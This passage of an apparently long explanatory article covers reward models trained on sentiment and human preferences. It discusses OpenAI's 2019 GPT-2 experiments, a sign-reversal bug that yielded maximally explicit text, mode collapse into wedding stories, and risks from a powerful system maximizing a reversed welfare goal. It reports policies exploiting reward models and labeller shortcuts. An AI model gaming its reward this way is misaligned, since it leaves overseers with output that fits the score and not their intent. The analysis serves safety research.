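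The two rewards changed the text in different ways, and the 77% is good evidence that the classifier's score was a poor substitute for these labellers' idea of a happy continuation, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The classifier was trained on reviews rather than novels, and it measured a writer's opinion rather than characters' moods. The paper also doesn't report how far the classifier-trained model in this comparison had moved from the base model, and that distance could account for part of the gap.

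The result also does not show that the human-trained model wrote better fiction or that anyone felt better for reading it. The labellers had to pick the happiest continuation, so they were still judging how pleasant the text was. A reader who wanted to know whether the villagers got any help might well prefer the kidnapping report.

### The same labellers as judges

A further problem with the comparison, which Ziegler and colleagues raise, is that the judges came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained one of the two models. The team calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". It shows that training fitted the labellers' choices, but not that those choices capture what the researchers care about. The training also rewards a policy for exploiting any quirks in how people label. The team printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

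In the summarization task, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. OpenAI thought the human summaries conveyed the overall message better, and suspected that labellers were saving time by choosing copied sentences, which are easy to check for accuracy. In the sentiment task, a mention of a smile would be just as quick to spot, but nobody tested whether labellers used it as a shortcut.

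The agreement rates give some indirect evidence. Several labellers answered the same queries, and two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 of those queries for each task. The table shows how often two people picked the same continuation or summary out of four. Random picks would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
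| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% for researchers and labellers, which are the appendix's figures for two labellers, so it probably mixed up the rows.)

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two of the four continuations are often about equally cheerful. Suppose every query has one continuation that people tend to favour, and anyone who doesn't pick it chooses at random among the other three. These agreement rates would then imply that the sentiment labellers pick the favourite about 56% of the time and the researchers about 78%. If both groups had the same favourites, a researcher and a labeller would agree about 47% of the time. The measured rate was 44%, plus or minus five points, so the labellers seem to judge sentiment as the researchers do, but less consistently.

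For summaries, the same calculation predicts 52% agreement between a researcher and a labeller, well above the measured 38%. The labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers. A habit that the labellers shared but the researchers lacked, such as rewarding copying, could explain this.

Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of choices, which is how a reward model can learn something useful from labellers who agree only 38% of the time. Errors caused by a habit the labellers share don't cancel out in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a case in which labellers favour answers that agree with a user's stated view. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted reward model, the reward favours agreement because it accurately reflects the labellers' choices.

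The agreement figures make the sentiment result more believable as a measure of happy text, but they can't rule out a habit of judgement that the researchers and labellers shared. Scale's quality control may have strengthened any such habit, because it mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed and removed workers who did badly on them.

### Do newer reward models still favour pleasant words?

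Modern reward models learn from people's choices between whole answers to users' questions, and nobody tells these raters to pick the happiest answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still preferred pleasant words. They examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all of which ranked well on a public leaderboard in January 2025.

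They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because each model scored every token, its top-ranked token is the best possible one-token answer according to that model.

For the smallest model, which is based on Gemma, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity", "HOPE", "bliss" and "JOY". "LOVE" scored 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the average of −5.3 for tokens shared by the Llama and Gemma vocabularies. Slurs and words for violent crimes scored lowest. Some form of "love" scored highest for eight of the ten models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" scored highest for the other two.

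"Love" is also a sensible answer to the question, so the researchers compared the scores with two standard lists of positive and negative words, one of which rates words from −5 to +5. Positive words scored higher, as expected. In eight of the ten models, the score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so scores differed more between a good word and a wonderful one than between a bad word and a terrible one. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may come from asking raters which response is better, never which is worse. If so, the usual way of collecting preferences could make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers.

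When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the scores were also more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this effect individually. The newer models mostly reward words that suit the question, whereas the 2019 classifier would presumably have preferred "love" to "war" whatever was asked.

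Some preference for pleasantness seems to remain. The researchers used an optimization method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens from the smallest model. The highest-scoring answers they found to the "worst thing" question generally scored lower than those to the "greatest" or "best" questions. Answers that called the matter subjective scored well on both kinds of question, especially the negative one. The researchers think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate.

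The ten reward models' rankings also differed from human rankings. On the website EloEverything, more than 12,000 users made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They ranked the universe first, gravity seventh and breathing about sixteenth. The reward models placed all three at around 320th on average, and five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first. Most of their other top choices were also feelings or states of mind, such as hope and happiness. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so the comparison is only rough.

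Part of the preference for "love" may have little to do with human choices. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to get higher scores, and in half of the models this held for the "greatest thing" question even after the researchers accounted for sentiment. A follow-up using 54 versions of the question, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that reward models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Those built on Llama gave relatively more weight to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

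The team then trained its own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data. The difference shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but became small only at roughly 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues also built their reward model from a language model, one fine-tuned on novels, and used only 5,000 choices. Some of the smiling in their samples could therefore come from how novels show happiness, with the labellers' choices merely bringing it out.

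One-word answers are an extreme test, and the preference looks much weaker in full responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses human preference data in which the chosen responses were slightly more joyful and loving in tone and the rejected ones slightly angrier, but sentiment scores barely separated the two groups. Researchers still treat sentiment as a possible source of error. A benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) includes it, along with length and flattery, among seven superficial qualities that can sway a reward model.

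## The sign error that trained for the worst text

During the 2019 experiments, a code refactor introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. By then the model continued every opening, however innocent, with sexually explicit text. They called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

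"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes the error in one paragraph, which OpenAI's announcement repeats almost word for word. Neither includes the faulty code, so the error has to be explained from the algebra.

### Working through the signs

Averaged over the policy's text, the intended objective is the score minus the penalty, r − β·KL. With two signs to get wrong, there are four possible objectives:

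| Objective | Text that training favours |
|---|---|
| r − β·KL | Fluent, with a high score (the intended result) |
| r + β·KL | Text the base model would hardly ever write |
| −r + β·KL | The same, with a preference for low scores |
| −r − β·KL | Fluent, with a low score |

If "the reward" in the paper means only the score r, reversing the signs of both the score and the penalty gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language. That should have produced gibberish, but the text stayed coherent.

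If "the reward" means the whole total, including the penalty, reversing it also gives −r + β·KL, which explains the team's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. Then reversing only the KL term gives −r − β·KL, which matches what they saw. This reading is an inference, but it seems to be the only one that fits both the remark and the outcome.

The pull towards gibberish under −r + β·KL is very strong. The best policy for that objective always writes the same string y, whichever one maximizes

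−r(x,y) − β log ρ(y|x)

The second term is a bonus for text that is improbable under the base model. Hugging Face found that β started at 0.15 in OpenAI's released code for the style tasks. At that value, a sentence with a probability of e^(−60) gets a bonus of 9, and a nonsense string with a probability of e^(−200) gets 30. The reward model's scores for ordinary text had a standard deviation of 1, so a low score could hardly offset the difference of 21. The controller that adjusts β would have made the problem worse, because a larger β here increases the bonus for straying from the base model. At 2% per update, β grows sevenfold in 100 updates.

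The released code is consistent with the double reversal but can't confirm it, because the released version trains normally. Hugging Face describes the program as computing a KL term for each token, adding the reward model's score at the last token, and training on the sum. A sign error could therefore occur in the KL term or in the total. Such errors are easy to make. Hugging Face's own worked example omits the minus sign before the KL term, so following it literally would reward the policy for diverging from the original model.

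*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script published under the pen name Writer, gives the same account of the signs. It suggests that someone deleted a single minus sign in code that both the penalty and the total relied on, but acknowledges that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

A single sign reversal in the right place would do the same damage as two that happen to cancel. If a programmer mixes up the "positive" and "negative" outputs of a sentiment classifier, for example, r changes sign before the program subtracts the penalty, and the objective becomes −r − β·KL.

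### Why the worst text was explicit

The ideal policy for the reversed objective is the earlier formula with one sign changed:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(−r(x,y)/β)

With the sign flipped, training favoured whatever text the reward model scored lowest, provided the base model might plausibly write it. Those scores depended on the labellers' instructions. Labellers could choose a sad continuation if the other three were sadder, but they were told never to choose an explicit one.

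(The paper's account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", which fits the team's earlier 1-to-10 scale better than a choice among four. The accident may date from that period, or the wording may just be loose.)

A reward model trained on choices between texts learns which texts reliably lose but much less about how bad they are. Suppose an explicit continuation with score s competes with three others that score 0, and the labeller picks one of those three. The loss is log(3 + e^s), which falls from 1.39 at s = 0 to 1.14 at s = −2, but only to 1.10 at s = −6. Once the model has learned that a text loses, lowering its score further barely reduces the loss, so training does little to separate bad texts from dreadful ones. The lowest scores are therefore imprecise, and the lowest-scoring text need not be the one people would call the worst if asked directly.

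Training with the sign reversed can make a rare kind of text most of the model's output. In an invented example, the base model writes neutral text 89.9% of the time, sad text 10% and explicit text 0.1%, with scores of 0, −2 and −6. At β = 0.5, correct training produces 99.8% neutral text and almost no explicit text. Reversed training produces 96% explicit text, 3% sad text and less than 1% neutral text.

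The penalty does little to stop this. The reversed policy in the example diverges from the base model by about 6.5 nats, below the team's target of 10 for sentiment with human labellers. A policy that writes only one kind of text, in the same proportions as the base model within that kind, diverges by −log p, where p is that kind's share of the base model's output. At 10 nats, a policy can therefore write exclusively a kind of text that the base model produces once in 22,000 attempts. The base model was trained on novels, so explicit scenes were probably much more common than that.

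So "least positive" meant whatever ranked last under the instructions. That was explicit text, which may well be happy, rather than text about sadness or suffering. If the team had reversed the Amazon classifier, the policy would more likely have written angry complaints, as the 2017 review model did when Radford and colleagues held its sentiment unit at the negative extreme.

### A cord that any labeller could pull

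Ziegler and colleagues thought a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the accident. The cord lets any worker on an assembly line flag a fault and stop the line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop the training.

The labelling system recorded only which continuation a labeller chose, so a labeller who saw four explicit continuations had no permitted answer and no way to report the problem.

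The proposal assumes that labellers see the policy's text while it trains, so the faulty run presumably used online collection. OpenAI typically got a label back about 30 minutes after generating a sample, so a labeller could have raised the alarm fairly early in the overnight run. Without the cord, more labelling may have made things worse. Writer points out that every rejection taught the reward model more about what people disliked, and the reversed sign then rewarded the policy for producing it.

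A cord is less useful in other set-ups. In the offline runs, labellers saw only the base model's text, so they would not have noticed the error. The team planned to switch to collecting labels in batches between training runs, so labellers would see a reversed policy's text only after a run had ended. When a classifier supplies the reward, there are no labellers to pull the cord.

An automatic check could have monitored the run overnight, though. During online runs, the team regularly asked labellers to choose among two continuations from the policy and two from the base model. A policy as good as the base model would lose 20 such comparisons in a row about once in a million tries, so a program could safely stop training after such a streak. A graph of the reward might not have helped, because the curve also rises when a run succeeds on the reversed objective.

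### Reversing a measure of welfare

The GPT-2 bug produced offensive text that the researchers could throw away. If a powerful system had a reward meant to track welfare and the sign were reversed, it would look for ways to bring about the outcomes that the original reward scored lowest. Two years before the bug became public, Yudkowsky (2017) described this danger in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, using an AI system that contains an exact formula, V, for everything people value and that would maximize −V if one sign were changed. Yudkowsky calls an outcome worse than everyone's quick death a hyperexistential catastrophe and argues that designers should keep a system far from any design that would cause one.

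An obvious fix is to add a decoy term, W, to the system's original goal, V. Under W, the worst possible event is something harmless, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If U = V + W changes sign, the system fills the universe with pieces of paper instead of torment. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because a system that can revise its own goals would notice that only the decoy term gives anyone a reason to cause the event, and would delete the term. A possible repair is to choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway.

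The GPT-2 accident points to another weakness. The bug most likely reversed one part of the objective more times than the other. If an error reverses V but not W, the system maximizes −V + W, so it avoids the paper and still seeks the worst outcomes for people.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the labels. If labellers give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, a system with its sign reversed has no direct guide to the worst outcomes, though Yudkowsky allows that it might still find them indirectly.

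In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares the harm from reversing a goal of increasing happiness with the harm from reversing a goal of reducing suffering. Both happiness and suffering are rare compared with the amounts that could exist, so a system that minimized happiness would have relatively little to remove, while one that maximized suffering could add an enormous amount. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If we call that amount one unit, a system that worked as intended could prevent at most one unit, and a system with its goal reversed could create about a million. By this calculation, giving a system the goal of reducing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of reversal exceeds one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't settle on that conclusion overall.

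An objective that counted only happiness would avoid the problem, since its minimum is a world with no happiness, not one full of torment. (Tomasik suggests, with a smiley, that this may be the only good argument for such a view.)

The invented example from before shows what these protections cost. The table gives the shares of neutral, sad and explicit text at β = 0.5 under three ways of scoring them:

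| Scores for neutral, sad and explicit text | After correct training | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −2, −6 (full scale) | 99.8%, 0.2%, almost 0% | 0.5%, 3.2%, 96.2% |
| 0, −2, −2 (one label for everything bad) | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.002% | 14%, 85%, 0.9% |
| 0, 0, 0 (nothing below neutral) | 89.9%, 10%, 0.1% | 89.9%, 10%, 0.1% |

If no text scores below neutral, a sign reversal is harmless here, but correct training no longer removes bad text. Giving all bad text a single label keeps nearly all the benefit of correct training, and a reversal then mostly produces the most common kind of bad text instead of the lowest-ranked kind. But a single label works only if the designers never need the system to choose between two bad outcomes. A measure of welfare that scored a headache the same as torture would be a poor guide for medicine. The sentiment classifier's log odds have neither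 protection, since they can fall as far below zero as they can rise above it.

The GPT-2 accident prompted a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about how likely a similar bug is to cause a catastrophe. One commenter put the chance that such a bug kills everyone before anybody notices at under one in a million, for a system that starts out knowing nothing. In this commenter's experience, a system trained on a reversed goal usually learns nothing. Another objected that a reversed goal is dangerous only if everything else is nearly perfect, including the system's description of what people value, and that GPT-2's output was far from the worst possible.

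Others replied that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company, and that more care in future might lower the odds only about tenfold. One thought the remedy was cheap, perhaps an extra hour of reading the code. The sceptic expected similar bugs to happen again, without much effect on the world. (One in a million is also the threshold in Tomasik's calculation, but neither figure rests on data.)

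According to Ziegler and colleagues, the run finished before anyone noticed the problem. One commenter said instead that OpenAI had seen it and switched the system off, and the most common objection was that people would do this. The accident was harmless because GPT-2 could only write text, so it is weak evidence that people would catch a reversed goal in time.

The point about systems that learn nothing doesn't fit the case well either. GPT-2 already wrote fluent English when the reversed training began, and the remaining KL penalty preserved that ability. The sceptic allowed that a reversed goal could be dangerous in a system that was already very capable, but doubted that anyone would build such a system by inserting a finished goal into it. GPT-2 got its reversed goal through many small updates, so its text must have passed through intermediate stages that a person, or a program comparing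 it with the base model's, could have caught.

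## The model that turned every story into a wedding party

In another OpenAI run, the team accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. The reward had the right sign and the text stayed readable, but whatever opening the policy got, its continuation would eventually describe a wedding party. This account comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, retells what Paul Christiano had described. Christiano co-authored the 2019 paper and was at OpenAI at the time of the run.

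The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the policy generated a section break mid-story and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

The account is second-hand, and Janus introduces it with "something like this". It omits the size of the model, the strength of the KL penalty, the number of openings tested and any sample of the text. It also doesn't identify the reward model, which could have been the Amazon review classifier or a model trained on labellers' choices. The team tried only openings from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the behaviour further.

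Still, the story is easy to believe because the 2019 experiments used the same basic setup, although a text would probably need more than their 24 tokens to move smoothly to a wedding. Janus also quotes published samples from a similar failure in OpenAI's later work on summaries. A policy overoptimized for summary quality summarized Reddit posts using one template, including misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise".

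Janus called such behaviour mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on an older kind of generative model. It means that a trained model gives nearly the same output to many inputs.

### Confidence is not intensity

One commenter on the post suggested that the model wrote about weddings because its reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation no matter how the story began.

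This explanation relies on the fact that log odds measure how sure the classifier is that a text is positive, not how good the events in it are. Suppose readers label 3 out of 10,000 wedding scenes as negative. For scenes of recovery from a serious illness, they label 180 out of 10,000 as negative, because many of those scenes also describe pain and fear. A classifier that learned these frequencies would give wedding scenes log odds of about +8 and recovery scenes about +4. Most people would rather recover from a serious illness than attend a wedding, but the classifier scores the wedding higher.

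The problem comes partly from the labels, because Ziegler and colleagues reduced the Amazon ratings to two categories, which removed the difference between a satisfied customer and an overjoyed one. A classifier can still pick up some intensity, since strong praise is usually less ambiguous than faint praise. But a mildly pleasant event that people almost never describe unhappily can score higher than a wonderful one with a sad side.

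Human choices have a similar weakness. If a reward model gives one of two texts 4 points more than the other, it predicts that people will choose that text 98% of the time, though they might prefer it only slightly. A text that some people love and others dislike would get a smaller advantage.

### How a rare ending takes over

The ideal policy multiplies each continuation's base probability by e^(score/β). In an invented example, the base model gives a story a neutral ending 98% of the time, a pleasant one 1.9% of the time and a wedding 0.1% of the time. These endings score 0, 4 and 8, respectively.

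| β | Neutral | Pleasant | Wedding | Divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 94.3% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 6.8 |

Most of the change happens over a narrow range of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where one output overtakes another. Outputs 1 and 2 are equally likely when

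β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log ρ₁ − log ρ₂)

Here r is an output's score and ρ is its probability under the base model. For the neutral ending and the wedding, this gives 8 / log 980, or about 1.16. Below that value, the wedding is more likely.

A policy that writes only weddings diverges from this base model by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The 2019 team allowed 8 nats with the classifier and 10 with human labellers, so a complete collapse would fit within either target. Wedding scenes are common in novels, so the penalty protects much less against them than against gibberish.

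The collapse also depends on "wedding" scoring 4 points higher than "pleasant", a difference that barely changes the probability of "positive". If the designers capped the score at 4, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 would write 93% pleasant endings, 5% weddings and 2% neutral endings. The pleasant endings could still be as varied as they were before training.

### Why the opening made no difference

A reward model can pay attention to the opening and still cause the same collapse everywhere. Suppose its score is the sum of one number for the opening and another for the ending:

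r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)

The factor e^(a(x)/β) is then the same for every continuation of opening x, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A gloomy opening lowers the score of every ending equally, so it doesn't change which ending scores highest.

The opening still affects how likely the base model is to write a wedding. Suppose it ends one in 100 stories with a wedding when the opening is romantic, but only one in 100,000 when the opening is set on a submarine. With the other figures as before, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 writes a wedding 99.9% of the time after the romantic opening and 61% of the time after the submarine opening. At β = 0.25, even the submarine story ends in a wedding 99.98% of the time.

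Unlike a sentiment reward, a reward for doing what a user asks has a different best answer for each request. The same commenter used this to explain why a chatbot-style model that Janus studied had different stock answers for different kinds of question, while the sentiment policy had only one. Janus speculated that these answers might merge into one as training continues. Under the formula, that would happen only if the same answer scored best for all the questions.

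Janus saw the section break as a possible case of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving towards positions that leave more options open, because a break frees the rest of the text from the story so far. Janus predicted that breaks would be more common when no short, plausible transition was available, and also when optimization was heavier.

The formula gives a simpler explanation. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two outputs with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. Suppose a smooth route from the submarine to a wedding has a base probability of e^(−20), while a section break followed by a wedding has e^(−15). If both score the same, the trained policy uses the break about 150 times as often as the smooth route. The policy only needs to have learned from novels that a new scene can follow a break.

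This supports Janus's prediction about missing transitions. The other prediction needs an extra assumption, because the ratio of the probabilities of two equally scored routes doesn't depend on β. Heavier optimization would favour breaks over smooth transitions only if breaks scored higher, perhaps because they leave gloomy material behind sooner.

### A winner without a higher score

Weddings could also have won without scoring higher than other happy endings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the ratio between two outcomes changes when training maximizes the average reward with no penalty:

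d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is how far its reward lies above the average. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, so of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gains faster. This widens the gap between them, which makes their next updates even more unequal.

Suppose a policy starts with 97% neutral endings, 2% weddings and 1% homecomings, and that weddings and homecomings have the same positive score while neutral endings score 0. Solving the equations shows that by the time neutral endings have fallen to 1%, weddings make up 97% of the output and homecomings only 2%, so weddings have gone from twice as common as homecomings to about fifty times as common.

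An ideal policy with a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at two to one. The equation also assumes a separate adjustable number for each outcome, whereas a language model's parameters affect many texts at once. But it does suggest an alternative to the commenter's explanation. Weddings may have won because they are the most common joyful occasion in novels. Someone with the original reward model could test this by scoring a range of happy endings. If weddings did not score highest, the classifier's confidence alone would not explain the result.

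The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs. In a small grid with four equally good goal areas, a standard method settled on one, and the corrected version found all four. For stories, a designer would first have to decide which texts count as the same outcome, since two wedding stories rarely match word for word.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all outputs above a chosen quality threshold end up equally likely. Their method improved quality and variety in tests on language models and models that generate molecules.

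### Good stories that are all alike

The gibberish from the 2019 run without a penalty was obvious from a single sample, but a reader who sees only one wedding story may find nothing wrong, because it can be fluent, coherent and happy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this as a general problem with mode collapse. The reward rises, the KL divergence settles and each output scores well, so only a measurement across many outputs reveals the failure, and most training set-ups don't include one. The reward can't correct the failure either, because it scores each text separately and doesn't fall when the model repeats the same kind of story.

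*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety using the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. In the invented example, two stories from the base model would both end in a wedding once in a million tries, compared with 98.7% of the time at β = 0.5. For longer texts, the paper replaces exact matches with a similarity score. Detecting the wedding problem in full would also require comparing responses across prompts, since a model could give one fixed answer to each prompt without giving the same answer to all of them.

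Counting different words can miss a loss of diversity in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from the open model Olmo 3 at each stage of post-training. On a creative-writing task, the finished reasoning version used far more varied phrases than the base model, scoring 0.80 against 0.23, but the average difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge still preferred its individual stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

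### Does preference training cause mode collapse?

Janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the post's title. The post's main example was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Janus reported that the model kept answering the question "are bugs real?" by saying that there was no one answer. A commenter who checked the probabilities found that only about 36% of replies began that way, while about half said that bugs are real. When Janus asked for a random number up to 100, the model strongly favoured 97. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train this model, and added a correction and an apology. OpenAI later documented that it had used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate human-written answers and highly rated samples from models.

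The main example therefore became evidence that mode collapse can happen without reinforcement learning. The correction did not affect the wedding and summary policies, since both had a reward model.

In 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning on human comparisons. It didn't show the preference for 97, and on one prompt the base model's answers were the least varied of all. The researchers argued that a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, should keep a policy's variety close to the base model's, but they accepted that overoptimized policies lose variety. Their tests mostly covered the choice of a single number on a handful of prompts, so they are weak evidence about a policy pushed too far on sentiment. A commenter objected that a story could have many possible next words at every step and still always end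 at a wedding.

Some loss of variety is also intended. If an assistant is 80% sure a claim is true, it should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five.

The theoretical dispute is partly about what counts as mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives every output some probability, as long as the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they require all high-reward outputs to be *likely*. In the table above, neutral endings never disappear, but the policy at β = 0.5 has collapsed by any practical standard, since a reader would need about 9,000 stories to find one.

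Developers make this worse by choosing low values of β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two phrases that the base model uses equally often. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy uses the majority's choice 98% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because the reward model would already describe the preference correctly.

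Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that the training data matter as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues compared three ways of training the model, measuring how much its responses varied in meaning, on average, across 15 tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on choices between responses, without a separate reward model.

| Version | Change from supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
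|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Direct-answer model | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety while imitating answers from just two other models. The direct-answer model learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but DPO then removed much of what remained.

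The 93% is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because none of those runs rewarded creative writing. The resulting stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better. A reward could have a large effect where it did apply. On school mathematics problems, the direct-answer model lost 37% of the base model's variety during the reinforcement learning stage, as probability moved to the most common correct method.

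Skobelev and colleagues found that language models don't always lose variety, and that training can restore it. Three of the four small chat models they tested repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. On programming problems, some models gave more varied solutions than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved variety towards the human level, whether it had started above or below it. This fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of human answers, so more data brings the model's answers closer to that distribution. A policy trained on sentiment has a different target, which may consist almost entirely of wedding stories when β is low.

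### Book reviews that are nearly all favourable

Models trained for general use show a milder positive bias. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, chose 742 books with ten human reviews each from Goodreads and had five language models write up to ten reviews of each book. A sentiment classifier labelled every review 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The researchers then counted the books whose average label was above 0.95, which means every review was positive, since no book had more than ten reviews in a set.

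| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Llama 2 after RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

This measure makes the gap look larger than it is for individual reviews. If all books were equally well liked, the figures would imply that about 70% of the human reviews were positive, 75% of the base model's, 92% of Vicuna's and 98% of Llama 2 Chat's. The classifier may also widen the gap, since it mislabels about 9% of a standard test set and a person's mixed review is probably harder to label than a chatbot's plain praise.

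Even so, the difference between the base model and the chat models is too large to dismiss. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety the most, though Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat also learned from different data. Vicuna's result shows that a model can become much more positive without any reinforcement learning.

Simple remedies helped only a little. When the researchers asked Llama 2 Chat to write as various named people, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97%. Sampling more randomly damaged the text before it restored variety. At the most random setting, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were coherent.

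Unlike the wedding policy, these models had no reward specifically for positive sentiment. Wu and colleagues suspect that preference training picked up people's general liking for positive text. A small preference can have a large effect after optimization, so this could be true even though sentiment barely separated chosen responses from rejected ones in the preference data described earlier. Suppose raters choose the more favourable of two otherwise equal reviews 57% of the time. If 75% of the base model's reviews are positive, then at β = 0.1, 98% of the ideal policy's reviews would be.

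## Chatbots rewarded for their own cheerfulness or for their users'

Unlike a story, a conversation has two texts for a classifier to score, the chatbot's message and the user's reply. The reply seems closer to what matters, because the chatbot may have affected how the user feels. In 2019 and 2020, a group at MIT trained chatbots on sentiment scores and had people rate the chatbots after live conversations.

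*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) rewarded chatbots for their users' sentiment, among other things. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used more data and also tried rewarding a chatbot for its own sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques's papers for the KL constraint in their GPT-2 experiment.

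### From a message to a number

The MIT group scored sentiment with DeepMoji, a network that predicts which emoji belongs with a text. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 billion tweets, each containing at least one of 64 common emojis (*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, 2017). The emojis served as ready-made labels, much as star ratings do for product reviews.

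DeepMoji's top guess was right 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing, and the right emoji was among its top five 44% of the time. This is better than it sounds, because several emojis can suit the same sentence, so a wrong guess may still have the right mood.

For each message, DeepMoji gives 64 emoji probabilities that add up to one. Jaques and colleagues chose a weight for each emoji by hand, with higher weights for more positive emojis, then multiplied each probability by its emoji's weight and added the results. Suppose a message gets 50% for a heart, 30% for a mild smile and 20% for a crying face, and that the weights are 1, 0.5 and −1. The score is then 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.45.

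A weighted average can't exceed the largest weight. This reward therefore has an upper limit, unlike the log odds used with GPT-2.

The score measures which emojis people tend to attach to similar messages, which isn't quite the same as how the writer feels. Felbo and colleagues point out that people sometimes add a positive emoji to a fairly negative text.

Some evidence suggested that the user's sentiment could be a useful reward. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the same group collected 565 ratings of 12 chatbots from people who had just talked to them. The user's sentiment predicted these ratings better than standard automatic measures did, and many people left soon after writing something negative. But the chatbots had not been trained to improve users' sentiment. The paper also warns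 against exploiting sentiment when a chatbot talks to itself, because this lowered ratings, especially for diversity.

### Learning from a fixed set of chats

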